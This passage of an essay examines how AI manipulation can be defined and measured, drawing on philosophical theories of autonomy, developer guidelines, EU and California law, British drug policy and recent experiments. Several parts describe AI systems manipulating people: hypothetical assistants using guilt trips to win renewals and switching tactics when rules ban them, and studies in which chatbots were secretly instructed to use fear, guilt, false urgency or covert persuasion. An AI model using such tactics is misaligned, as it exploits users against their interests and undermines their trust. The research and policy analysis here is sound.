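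| She wishes she cared less, because she can't sleep. The companion used arguments she still thinks fair. She has kept her friends and manages her own money. | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The endorsement theory looks weakest when Denise wishes she cared less. In *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, a 1988 survey of the field, Christman observes that if autonomy requires approval, no desire a person disapproves of can be autonomous, and she would have to be perfect in her own eyes to be autonomous. If it requires only that she acknowledge the desire as hers, then a desire that someone implanted in her could count as autonomous.

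The historical theory seems too strict if it permanently disqualifies a conviction because of how it began. Suppose Denise is appalled by the record, spends a month reading the best defences of zoos, and still wants to close them. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, argues that if values someone first acquired under compulsion could never become her own, people would be helpless in the face of their history. A defender of the historical theory could reply that Denise's conviction now has a new history, which she accepts.

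Relational theories explain what seems wrong when Denise hands her decisions to the companion. But they may also deny autonomy to a woman who thinks carefully, is not manipulated, and joins a strict religious order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that "autonomy" would then apply only to lives that fit a particular political or theoretical outlook. It also notes the paradox that victims of oppression would be less responsible for their choices, and perhaps less eligible for democratic deliberation, than their oppressors. In *Autonomy's Substance*, Freyenhagen accepts that an account of autonomy may contain values, at least in a liberal society, and thinks the real question is whether reasonable people could accept them. That test would rule out some accounts, but reasonable people could still disagree about Denise.

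### Dworkin's difficulty

Gerald Dworkin saw that endorsing one's desires wasn't enough for autonomy, because someone else could produce the endorsement too. He added a condition of procedural independence, which requires that nothing has influenced a person's identification with her desires in a way that makes the process "alien" to her. He wrote that spelling out this condition requires distinguishing influences that subvert people's reflective and critical faculties from those that improve them.

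That is very close to the distinction the judge wanted autonomy to explain. The judge decides whether the companion manipulated Denise by asking whether it undermined her autonomy. Under Dworkin's formula, that depends on whether the companion subverted her reflection, and manipulation is one of the standard ways of doing so. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) includes manipulation among the obstructions that procedural independence rules out, and says such a theory must spell out the conditions.

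Dworkin could not simply drop the condition. If Denise's approval of her devotion has to be autonomous, it seems to need approval from a still higher level, and so on endlessly. If the series stops at an approval that isn't autonomous, her autonomy has no foundation, which Christman calls the "ab initio problem". Frankfurt replied in 1987 that the series can stop at a decisive endorsement, one a person makes believing that no further accurate inquiry would change her mind. Christman objects that a hypnotist could tell someone to keep endorsing a desire even after learning about the hypnosis. The companion could do something milder by telling Denise every few weeks that people who question her motives are only defending zoos.

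It isn't clear that the higher levels are more truly hers either. Marilyn Friedman imagined a woman who was raised to believe that housework is her duty but still hates washing the dishes. That hatred may reflect her real self better than her principles do. Similarly, Denise's boredom at campaign meetings might be more her own than her devotion is.

In 1988 Dworkin described autonomy instead as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and either identify with them or change them. This makes circularity easier to avoid, because a judge can ask whether Denise is still able to state a good argument for zoos, or to drop a claim that turns out to be false, without first deciding whether anyone manipulated her. Vice objects that a person can have this capacity and never exercise it. The objection matters here because the companion could leave Denise able to reconsider but keep her too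 busy and flattered to do so.

The judge would also need a standard for reflecting well, and people disagree about that as they do about good reasoning in general. This is still better than a circular definition, because a company can choose a standard and defend it.

### Autonomy now and autonomy overall

Another Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy case about Tonya and Irving raises the question of timing. Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Suppose he makes her feel that returning would betray everyone who helped her move out, although he knows none of them would see it that way. She stays away, and a year later she has far more control over her life than she would have had with her partner.

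If manipulation had to reduce a person's autonomy overall, Irving's guilt trip wouldn't count as manipulation. Yet it would have been better if he could have helped her without it, which suggests that something was wrong with the method even if he was right to use it. The encyclopedia's explanation is that he briefly undermined her autonomy, which counts against what he did, but increased it overall, which may justify him.

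Philosophers draw a similar distinction between local autonomy, which concerns a particular motive or choice, and global autonomy, which concerns the person as a whole. An addicted smoker can be an autonomous person while having no control over her smoking. A definition of manipulation should probably refer to the choice being influenced, and the effect on the rest of the person's life should be considered when judging whether the manipulation was justified. So the photo assistant's guilt trip was still manipulative even if the customer was later glad she had renewed.

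Sarah Buss would deny that Irving undermined Tonya's autonomy even briefly, because she thinks people who are manipulated still make their own choices. Her critics reply that false beliefs and pressure make people less able to achieve the ends they have chosen. This reply works poorly here, since Irving's pressure helped Tonya do what she had decided to do.

A better reply may be that "autonomy" can also refer to a right. In Christman's example, parents constantly surprise their adolescent with clothes and other belongings they have chosen for her. They treat her as if she couldn't judge such things for herself, though they don't damage her ability to do so. Irving may likewise have wronged Tonya by handling her decision for her, even if he left her ability to make decisions intact. Massimo Renzo makes a similar point about manipulation for someone's own good. The manipulator may want the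 person to reach her own goal, but he doesn't treat her as free to choose whether to pursue it.

Irving also has to know which of Tonya's wishes is autonomous. If she longs for her partner but wishes she didn't, the endorsement theory supports him. If she has thought about it for weeks and changed her mind, her latest decision may be as autonomous as her earlier one, and her partner could say that Irving is the one overriding her. Irving could then appeal to a relational theory, on which going back would place her under someone else's control, but he would be choosing the theory to fit the answer.

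### Working without an exact definition

Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation has "combinatorial vagueness". Unlike baldness, which is vague along one scale, the amount of hair, manipulation has many associated features, including deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, and playing on non-rational impulses. On her account, no single feature is necessary or sufficient, so people can agree about every feature of a message and still be unsure whether it is manipulative.

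Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, develops this approach with ten criteria. Two concern the kind and intensity of the influencer's intention. The others are:

- getting into the target's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
- a lack of transparency
- the effect on the target
- whether the influence serves the influencer
- making the target a pawn in a larger plan
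- a low expectation of being influenced in that setting.

The more of these features an influence has, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation. The companion's treatment of Denise has most of them, although its intentions are doubtful. The photo assistant's line about shared memories has fewer, but it still exploits a vulnerability for the company's benefit. Cohen thinks people recognise manipulation by perceiving it, and that perception determines which combinations of features qualify. This describes ordinary judgement well, but two judges who perceive the same message differently have little to argue from.

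Cohen also counts a lot of harmless influence as manipulation, such as calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes smoothly. He denies that manipulation is even typically bad, so the company couldn't use his criteria alone to decide which messages to stop.

Allen Wood's objection to moralised definitions applies to defining manipulation as whatever influence is wrong. He compares such definitions to defining murder as wrongful homicide, which nobody could use to find out whether a particular killing was wrong. A definition may still help explain why manipulation is usually bad, for instance by linking it to deception, as long as a judge can identify the deception without first deciding that it was wrong.

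An appeal to autonomy can bring moral judgments into a definition less openly. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists would take it as a sign that a person lacks autonomy if her values are morally flawed or clearly bad for her. A judge who held this view and thought closing zoos was cruel to endangered species could conclude that Denise's devotion wasn't autonomous, while a judge who supported the campaign might see nothing wrong. Sarah Skwire made a related complaint about a book by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, suggesting that they call certain sales practices manipulative because they consider the resulting purchases too irrational for people to have made freely.

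Some philosophers think practical work can proceed without settling these questions. Anne Barnhill recommends identifying the specific feature that makes people call an influence manipulative, then asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. In the line about shared memories, the feature might be that the assistant claims a relationship it doesn't have. The company could investigate this without a theory of autonomy. But if it banned each troubling feature it found, it would be compiling a list again, and the assistant could substitute tactics that weren't on the list.

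Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some independent right. A false deadline might infringe a right not to be deceived. It is harder to say which right the "before you go" hook infringes, since everything in it was true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this kind of difficulty for Gibert, who has to show that every clearly wrongful case infringes a right, and that we have some reason to believe in that right besides wanting to condemn the case.

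In 2025, Sunstein proposed a legal right against certain forms of manipulation. He thinks an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. This makes sense for a law, which can cover the worst cases and leave the rest unregulated. But the photo company has to decide about every message its assistant sends, including those near the boundary. If the assistant is trained to win renewals, most of its messages may end up there.

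### Vague, disputed or circular

People who call agency-based definitions vague may mean that they have no sharp boundary. Asking "Are you sure?" forty times is nagging and asking once isn't, but there is no exact number at which nagging begins. A company can deal with this by allowing the question at most twice, much as legislators set speed limits, and accepting a few odd results.

A disagreement about the core is harder to settle. Two judges might agree on every fact about Denise, including that she has read the record and dropped her friends, and still disagree about her autonomy because one holds a historical theory and the other a relational one. Her case isn't borderline for either judge, so a numerical limit wouldn't help, and someone has to choose a theory.

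A circular definition is worse than a vague one, because a judge can't apply it without already knowing whether the case is manipulation. Cohen's complaint that definitions rely on a prior sense of manipulation is less serious. A judge who recognises clear cases may still use such a definition to decide the others, unless it refers her back to manipulation whenever she is in doubt.

The criteria have these problems to different degrees. A rule against hidden influence is mostly vague in borderline cases, since judges can disagree about how easily a customer could have noticed the influence. A rule against impairing reason depends on a standard of good reasoning, which is itself disputed. It can also become circular when applied to emotional appeals.

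Consent is the criterion most exposed to circularity, because manipulation can invalidate the agreement that was supposed to rule it out. It is also vague about how much a company must disclose. Tarsney's version of endorsement is mainly vague about how much time is enough and which information is relevant. Its core is also open to dispute once the influence has changed what a person values, and it would become circular if its conditions had to be free of manipulation.

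Autonomy has all three problems, so it would be a poor replacement for any of the other criteria when judging single messages. Autonomy in the global sense that interested Dworkin would also be too coarse, since a customer who renews her photo plan out of guilt is still a self-governing person afterward.

Denise's case is different because she may have noticed what the companion was doing, agreed to it, and come to endorse the result. A judge who still thinks something went wrong needs a theory of when her values are her own. The company could choose the historical theory and allow only changes she would have accepted beforehand. Another company might choose a relational theory and reach a different verdict. If both published their choice, people could find out what a companion's maker would count as going too far before they started talking to it.

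## How do laws and AI developers combine lists with agency criteria?

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude on 22 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the document is a crucial part of training and directly shapes the models' behavior. It applies a version of each of the three agency-based criteria to a different problem. It defines manipulation as influencing people by "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency", and deception as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so someone who only wants working code needn't learn to write it.

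Anthropic accompanies its definition of manipulation with lists of what Claude may and may not do. Claude may share evidence, give demonstrations and make well-reasoned arguments. It may also appeal to emotions or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not bribe people to believe something or exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

### What "illegitimate" adds

If every means of bypassing rational agency is illegitimate, the word "illegitimate" adds nothing, and even a friendly tone would be manipulative. If only some of these means are illegitimate, the word excludes a friendly tone, but a judge must already know which influences are acceptable. Allen Wood's objection to moralised definitions would then apply.

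The list of permitted means makes this less of a problem. The message about the brother's pictures appeals to guilt, but it is accurate and relevant, so Claude could send it. Claude could not send the line about shared memories, because it is inaccurate. The "before you go" hook is harder to classify because it is true but irrelevant to the customer's decision. A judge would have to decide whether curiosity counts as a psychological weakness.

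Anthropic acknowledges that such questions can get ethically complicated and wants Claude to draw on its understanding of human ethics to answer them. Under its version of the disclosure test, it is a warning sign if Claude wouldn't be comfortable revealing how it is trying to influence someone, or expects the person to be upset on finding out. The person's expected reaction seems a more useful sign than Claude's comfort, since a model that had learned to see nothing wrong with guilt trips would be comfortable revealing them.

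The definition also covers only *attempts* to influence people, so it doesn't clearly apply to a tactic that the model learned in training and uses without aiming at anything. Anthropic's list of what businesses can't make Claude do to their users is narrower than the general definition, because it prohibits psychological manipulation of users "against their own interests". The photo company could argue that its guilt trips serve customers' interests because most of them benefit from a backup. The general definition would still rule those messages out, but a business that read only the list might not realise this.

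A business could also ask Claude to write retention messages for another system to send. The honesty rules cover only Claude's own sincere assertions, so Anthropic would have Claude judge this request by the harm it might do. Anthropic lists seven things that Claude must never do, whatever its instructions, such as helping to build biological weapons, but manipulation as such isn't one of them. Anthropic reserves those absolute rules for flagrant cases and leaves most others to judgement.

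### OpenAI's red line and its account of agency

In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI committed not to allow their use for manipulation at scale or "for undermining human autonomy". The AI commentator thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version, issued on 29 October 2026, keeps these red lines. He also sees a widening contrast with Anthropic, because OpenAI still relies on principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character.

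According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new Model Spec organises its guidance around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This requires more than a ban on manipulation would, because an assistant that never bypassed anyone's reason could still leave a customer unable to compare two plans without its help.

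An OpenAI passage that thezvi quotes comes close to Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions. OpenAI says the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. For example, the model can point out that the user might later regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The model therefore uses hypothetical endorsement to decide what to mention, but follows the user's actual instructions.

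The difference matters for the customer who asked the assistant in January to argue with her if she tried to cancel in a bad mood. Under OpenAI's rule, a later instruction overrides an earlier one from the same person. If she asks to cancel in June without mentioning her January request, the assistant should remind her of it, but if she asks to cancel despite that request, the assistant should comply. thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. That would help someone who knows her own weaknesses, but it would also give the photo company a reason to collect such promises when customers join.

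Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban aims to protect people's ability to make autonomous decisions. But a system can impair that ability without breaking the law because, as Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains, a practice must meet all of the ban's conditions to be illegal.

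The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission adopted guidelines, which the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* describes as non-binding. The Commission's final version, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), is dated 29 July. Since 2 August 2025, a company that breaks the ban has risked a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

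| What Article 5(1)(a) requires | How the Commission reads it | The line about shared memories |
|---|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | This can include techniques that a system picked up in training | Probably meets the condition |
| A material distortion of behaviour, through an appreciable loss of the ability to make an informed decision | The effect must be substantial and go beyond lawful persuasion | Arguable, since she knows what both plans offer |
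| A decision the person would not otherwise have taken | The technique must plausibly have caused the decision | The company's own tests could show this for customers as a group |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its severity, scale and duration all matter | Very unlikely for one customer's subscription |

The first condition of the EU AI Act's ban lists broad kinds of technique rather than specific tactics, and one of its terms, "manipulative," itself needs a definition. The European Commission defines it in terms of agency, as covering techniques that are designed or objectively aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy and free choice. The Act's preamble adds that people may be aware of a technique and still be unable to resist it, so the ban isn't limited to hidden influence.

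The ban covers techniques with the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Without the words "or the effect", the word "purposefully" could have excluded the photo assistant, whose designers never planned a guilt trip. The Commission also gives the example of a system that learns to manipulate because the people who train it rate manipulative replies highly.

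The harm requirement limits the ban more than any other condition. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. These techniques clearly bypass reason, but the Commission considers the chatbot lawful under Article 5(1)(a) because significant harm is unlikely. The photo assistant's messages would probably be lawful for the same reason, unless a regulator added up small losses across a million customers.

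Denise's companion might be a better target. Denise has given away a third of her pay for months, which a regulator could call significant financial harm. But if her belief in the cause is really her own, it's hard to see the donations as harm. The harm condition seems more concrete than autonomy, but to apply it in her case, the regulator would still have to decide whether her belief is her own.

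### A blacklist backed by general clauses

The AI Act takes much of its wording from the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. The directive defines distorting a consumer's behaviour as appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes a purchasing choice she wouldn't otherwise have made. Deciding to keep a product counts as such a choice. Unlike the AI Act, the directive doesn't require significant harm, so it is more likely to cover the photo assistant.

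The directive combines this definition with a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. One entry bans trying to get an immediate decision by falsely stating that an offer will last only a very limited time. Another bans telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if she doesn't buy. An authority that proves a trader used one of these practices doesn't have to show that it had any effect on the consumer's thinking.

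A practice that isn't on the blacklist can still be prohibited as misleading or aggressive or, failing that, under a general clause against practices that fall short of professional diligence and distort the average consumer's decisions. When deciding whether a practice is aggressive, courts consider factors such as whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. That factor could apply to a message to a recent widow about her husband's pictures, even if everything in the message is true.

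In a 2015 case, the EU's Court of Justice applied the clause on misleading practices to an unlisted practice. A Hungarian customer who wanted to leave the cable company UPC asked what period his last bill covered. UPC gave him an end date that was a month too late. He timed his cancellation to match it and had to pay about €18 for service he didn't want. UPC argued that this was a single mistake affecting one person. The Court held that one wrong answer to one consumer could be a misleading practice, even if the company didn't intend it and the customer could have found the right date himself.

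The same reasoning would apply to the photo assistant's honest mistake about the price list. But the UPC case involved a false statement that anyone could check, so it gives little evidence of how well the clauses handle influence that leaves a person's beliefs accurate.

In Poland, the telephone company Orange sent couriers to customers' homes with contracts to sign on the spot, and the consumer authority called this aggressive. In 2019 the Court ruled that the practice wasn't aggressive in itself but could become so if a courier added pressure that made the customer uncomfortable and confused her thinking, for example by warning that signing later would mean worse terms, or by mentioning that his employer could give him a bad appraisal if she didn't sign.

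The appraisal example shows how a general clause can cover tactics that a blacklist misses. The blacklist bans traders from pleading that their jobs are in jeopardy, and pleading that they will get a bad appraisal is about the nearest unblocked strategy. A trader who switched to it would escape the blacklist but probably not the clause on aggressive practices. However, Orange and its customers had to wait years to learn whether the visits themselves were legal.

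The general clauses also do not specify how people ordinarily reason. The directive's standard is the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In a 2024 case about an Italian lender that offered customers unrelated insurance along with their loans, the Court of Justice held that biases can impair even this consumer's decisions. It also held that presenting the two offers together is not always unfair. National courts still have to decide when exploiting a bias is unfair.

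Even with these clauses, the blacklist has grown from its 31 entries in 2005. Amendments adopted in 2019 added four, including one against fake reviews, and amendments that took effect in September 2026 added 12 more, mostly about environmental claims and products that wear out early. Many of these practices could already be challenged as misleading, but now that they are listed, authorities don't have to prove that they mislead in each case.

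### Dark patterns in California

California's privacy law defines dark patterns in websites and apps by their effect on agency. A dark pattern is a user interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". If a business obtains a user's agreement through a dark pattern, that agreement doesn't count as consent. Because the definition refers to autonomy rather than consent, the law avoids one version of the circularity in which consent and manipulation are each defined in terms of the other.

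That definition alone is too general to program a website from, so California's regulations turn it into more specific requirements. For example, choices must be easy to understand, and refusing must be as easy as accepting. A banner that offers "Accept all" and "More information" fails because it has no equally simple way to refuse. A business's good intentions aren't decisive. If it knows that its interface impairs people's choices, the interface can count as a dark pattern even if the business didn't intend that effect.

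In 2025 California's privacy agency fined the carmaker Honda $632,500 for several violations. One was that its website required two steps to turn advertising cookies off but only one to turn them back on. The agency could prove this by counting clicks, without showing that any visitor's autonomy had suffered. In practice, it relied on the specific requirement, and the autonomy-based definition explained why the requirement existed.

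The requirement of equal steps wouldn't cover the photo assistant's line about shared memories. The assistant could offer "Keep" and "Cancel" as buttons of the same size and still write that line above them. The general definition might cover the line if a chatbot's words are part of its interface.

### When Britain defined drugs by their effect

British drug policy faced a similar substitution problem. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 controls drugs by listing them, some individually and others as chemical families. By the early 2010s, manufacturers were slightly altering banned molecules and shops were openly selling the results as "legal highs". In 2014, the EU's drugs agency recorded 101 substances it hadn't seen before.

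The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 banned the supply of any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The older lists of banned drugs stayed in force. The new definition was so broad that it needed a list of exemptions, including alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. Anthropic's list of legitimate means of influence similarly exempts what a broad definition of manipulation might otherwise cover.

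The open market collapsed quickly. More than 300 shops closed or stopped selling the drugs, and British websites stopped too. The share of people aged 16 to 24 in England and Wales who had used such drugs in the past year fell from 2.6% before the Act to 1.2% a year later. The number of new substances reported for the first time in Europe also fell, from 98 in 2015 to 51 in 2017, but China had banned more than 100 of them in late 2015, so this fall can't be attributed to the British law alone.

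Sellers could no longer make a drug legal by changing its molecule, but they could still change how they sold it. The Home Office's 2018 review of the Act found that open sales had largely ended and that supply had moved to street dealers. Use continued among homeless people and prisoners. Deaths involving these drugs in England and Wales fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rose to 125 in 2018. The definition did not remove demand for the drugs, much as a rule against manipulation would not change the photo assistant's reward.

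The courts then had to work out what the definition meant. In 2017, two prosecutions over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed because hospitals use it as a medicine and medicines are exempt. Later that year, the Court of Appeal decided that canisters sold for parties weren't medicines.

The government's scientific advisers concluded in 2016 that the Act didn't cover poppers, which people inhale for a brief rush, because they widen blood vessels and affect the brain only indirectly. The government agreed. But in 2018, in a case about nitrous oxide, the Court of Appeal held that an indirect effect was enough, which seemed to bring poppers back within the ban. Sellers who had relied on the official reading couldn't be sure it was still right.

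In November 2023 the government added nitrous oxide to the 1971 Act's lists, although the definition by effect had already covered the gas for seven years. The listing made possession for recreational use a crime.

The comparison with drug law probably makes agency-based definitions of manipulation look better than they are. Laboratories can test whether a substance acts on the same brain receptors as known drugs, and the government set up a programme to do this, but no comparable test shows whether a message impaired someone's reasoning. On the other hand, there is more reason to demand clarity from criminal law than from a company's rules for its own assistant, because a drug seller who misjudges whether a substance is covered faces prison.

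### Deciding in advance or afterwards

Legal scholars discuss the choice between a list and a general criterion as one between rules and standards. A rule, such as "no false deadlines", settles in advance what is allowed, while a standard, such as "no appreciable impairment of an informed decision", leaves a judge to decide afterwards. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules make most sense for conduct that happens often.

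Suppose it costs the photo company £50,000 to write and test a rule about one tactic, after which software can check each message for 1p. A human judge who applies the standard costs £2 per message. The rule is cheaper once the number of messages, n, is large enough that

n × (£2 − £0.01) > £50,000

which happens at about 25,000 messages. If an AI judge could apply the standard equally well for 5p, the rule wouldn't pay for itself until 1.25 million messages. Cheap judges therefore strengthen the case for standards, if their verdicts are any good.

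Kaplow's argument works best when people keep doing what the rule covers. The photo assistant stops using a banned tactic and moves to another, so each rule may apply to few messages before the company needs a new one. The old rule is still worth keeping, because the assistant would return to the tactic without it. But no rule covers the messages the assistant now sends, so they need the kind of judgement that takes more work.

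Standards can also deter acceptable conduct, which this calculation leaves out. A cautious business that can't tell exactly what is banned will avoid anything close to it, so an assistant under a vague ban might not mention the brother's pictures. Lists of permitted conduct help with this. Anthropic's allowance for accurate and relevant emotional appeals protects that message, just as the drug law's exemptions protect coffee.

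Drawing on the EU's consumer law, the company could blacklist tactics it has already judged manipulative, list some clearly acceptable messages, and apply an agency-based standard to everything else. When a new tactic repeatedly fails that standard, the company would add it to the blacklist, as Britain did with nitrous oxide. It would have to do this much faster than governments do, because the photo assistant can try thousands of new wordings in an afternoon. The EU took 14 years to make the first additions to its consumer blacklist.

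## Can an effect on rational agency be measured?

The photo company needs evidence of how a new message affects customers' reasoning before it can apply an agency-based standard to it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to collect such evidence through nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, most of whom talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

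They define manipulation as deliberately bypassing or impairing someone's capacity to reason. This builds on a framework that El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, proposed for the outputs of AI models. Under that framework, an output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour.
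- It works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
- It is likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making.

Only the condition about decision-making concerns agency, and it is the hardest to observe. Akbulut and colleagues measured what came before and after the decision-making, by counting manipulative tactics in the model's messages and recording whether people's beliefs and choices then changed.

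### Counting tactics and changed minds

Participants first stated a view on a scale from 0 to 100. Some judged a public policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Others divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. About a third then read cards with arguments for one side. The rest talked to the model, which had secret instructions to move them towards one option. These instructions also required manipulative tactics in half of the conversations, and prohibited inventing misinformation or deceiving anyone in the other half. Afterwards, everyone stated a view again and made choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as giving up part of a bonus.

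In the policy conversations, a second language model checked the first model's replies for eight tactics: guilt, fear, false urgency, false promises, pressure to conform, maligning a group, and making people doubt either those around them or their own perception. So the definition is based on agency, but the measurement uses a list of tactics. The second model found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the first model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it didn't.

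The researchers' counts also show how many people switched sides, among those who started out disagreeing with the cards or the model.

| Topic | One-sided cards | Model without instructions to manipulate | Model with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the instructions more than tripled the share of replies with a listed tactic, from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the rise in people switching sides, from 46% to 49%, could easily be due to chance. People's exposure to the tactics did differ. If the tactics fell at random across replies, the probability that a five-reply conversation contained at least one would be about 37% without the instructions (1 − 0.912⁵) and about 84% with them (1 − 0.697⁵).

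The model without these instructions still changed many more minds on policy than the cards did, and the list of tactics explains little of that difference. The model may have argued well, or it may have manipulated people in ways not on the list. The photo company needs to know which, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

The instructions made a significant difference in 3 of the 12 comparisons across the three topics, including the one for switching sides on health. But the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, because they had checked the judging model only on that topic. Perhaps the instructions affected the health result just by making the model better at conversation, since participants rated its knowledge of health at 3.32 out of 5 with the instructions and 2.78 without them.

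Not all the tactics seemed to work. People were less likely to move towards the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or made them doubt the people around them. These correlations are only suggestive, because the researchers didn't correct for testing many of them at once, and the model may have turned to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting.

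### Why a large effect doesn't show manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed beliefs and choices "persuasive efficacy", because people can change their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones. A true message about the free plan's limit might persuade many photo customers to renew, while the line about shared memories might persuade only a few. If the company looked for manipulation by ranking messages by their effect, it would flag the honest one. Simon (2026) observes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that people often conflate persuasion with manipulation.

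Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared covert and open influence. They assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two answers. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

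The covert chatbot would break a rule against hidden influence, and most users would probably have refused it if asked. The open conversation may have been entirely fair. So the covert chatbot was more plausibly manipulative but had a much smaller effect. This is reassuring about elections, but a small effect doesn't excuse the covert chatbot, just as failing to convince someone doesn't excuse a lie. The two effects also aren't directly comparable, because the covert chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, and some users may rarely have mentioned it.

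A large effect can also come mostly from supplying information. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The AI models moved people's views on British policies 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

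The AI models' advantage in changing views seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI model to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

Giving people more facts is rational persuasion only if they can assess those facts, and these listeners apparently couldn't assess much of what they were told. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changed views, and the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The AI models moved views by about 14 points on average, and any mixture of good argument and bluff could have produced that change.

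### How far judges agree

If effects can't identify manipulation, the company could ask judges to read the messages. Akbulut and colleagues tested their judging model on clear examples that outside experts had labelled, and it was right 94.8% of the time. They also tested it on harder examples, taken from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and it matched human raters only 57.3% of the time.

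Experts who labelled a small number of the hard examples agreed little with either the judging model or laypeople. Their agreement with the model was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their agreement with laypeople was −0.046, slightly worse than chance. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary messages, since this sample had no obviously innocent ones.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies from a manipulative chatbot. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.352 to 0.486 on a similar scale. A language model's agreement with them was only 0.010 to 0.106, so they gave up on using the model as a detector. The coders of the companion apps' farewells agreed far more closely, but they were sorting single goodbyes into six categories drawn from such messages.

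The DISARM team had much less trouble classifying what users did. Three researchers sorted users' replies into 16 kinds, such as asking for sources, offering a counterexample or simply going along. After practising together, they reached an agreement of 0.82, which suggests that resistance may be easier to recognise than the manipulation people ought to resist.

An unreliable judge makes any link between tactics and changed minds harder to detect, so Akbulut and colleagues might have found stronger correlations with a better one. But the judge's unreliability wouldn't explain why instructing the model to manipulate made so little difference on public policy, because that comparison depends on what the researchers told the model, not on how the judge labelled its replies. An unreliable judge would also be a poor guide for training an assistant.

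The targets' own opinions aren't a much better guide. In the policy conversations, people rated the model's helpfulness at 4.24 out of 5 when it had instructions to manipulate and 4.25 when it didn't. They rated it slightly less balanced with the instructions, at 3.50 against 3.70, although it was secretly arguing for one side in both cases.

### Telling people what the chatbot is doing

DISARM, the interface the paper is named after, exposes manipulation during a conversation. In an experiment published in October 2026, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as steering someone towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money. About half used DISARM, which warned them after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they could open any flagged reply to see the manipulative wording highlighted, the name of the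 tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve. People without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for people who had it.

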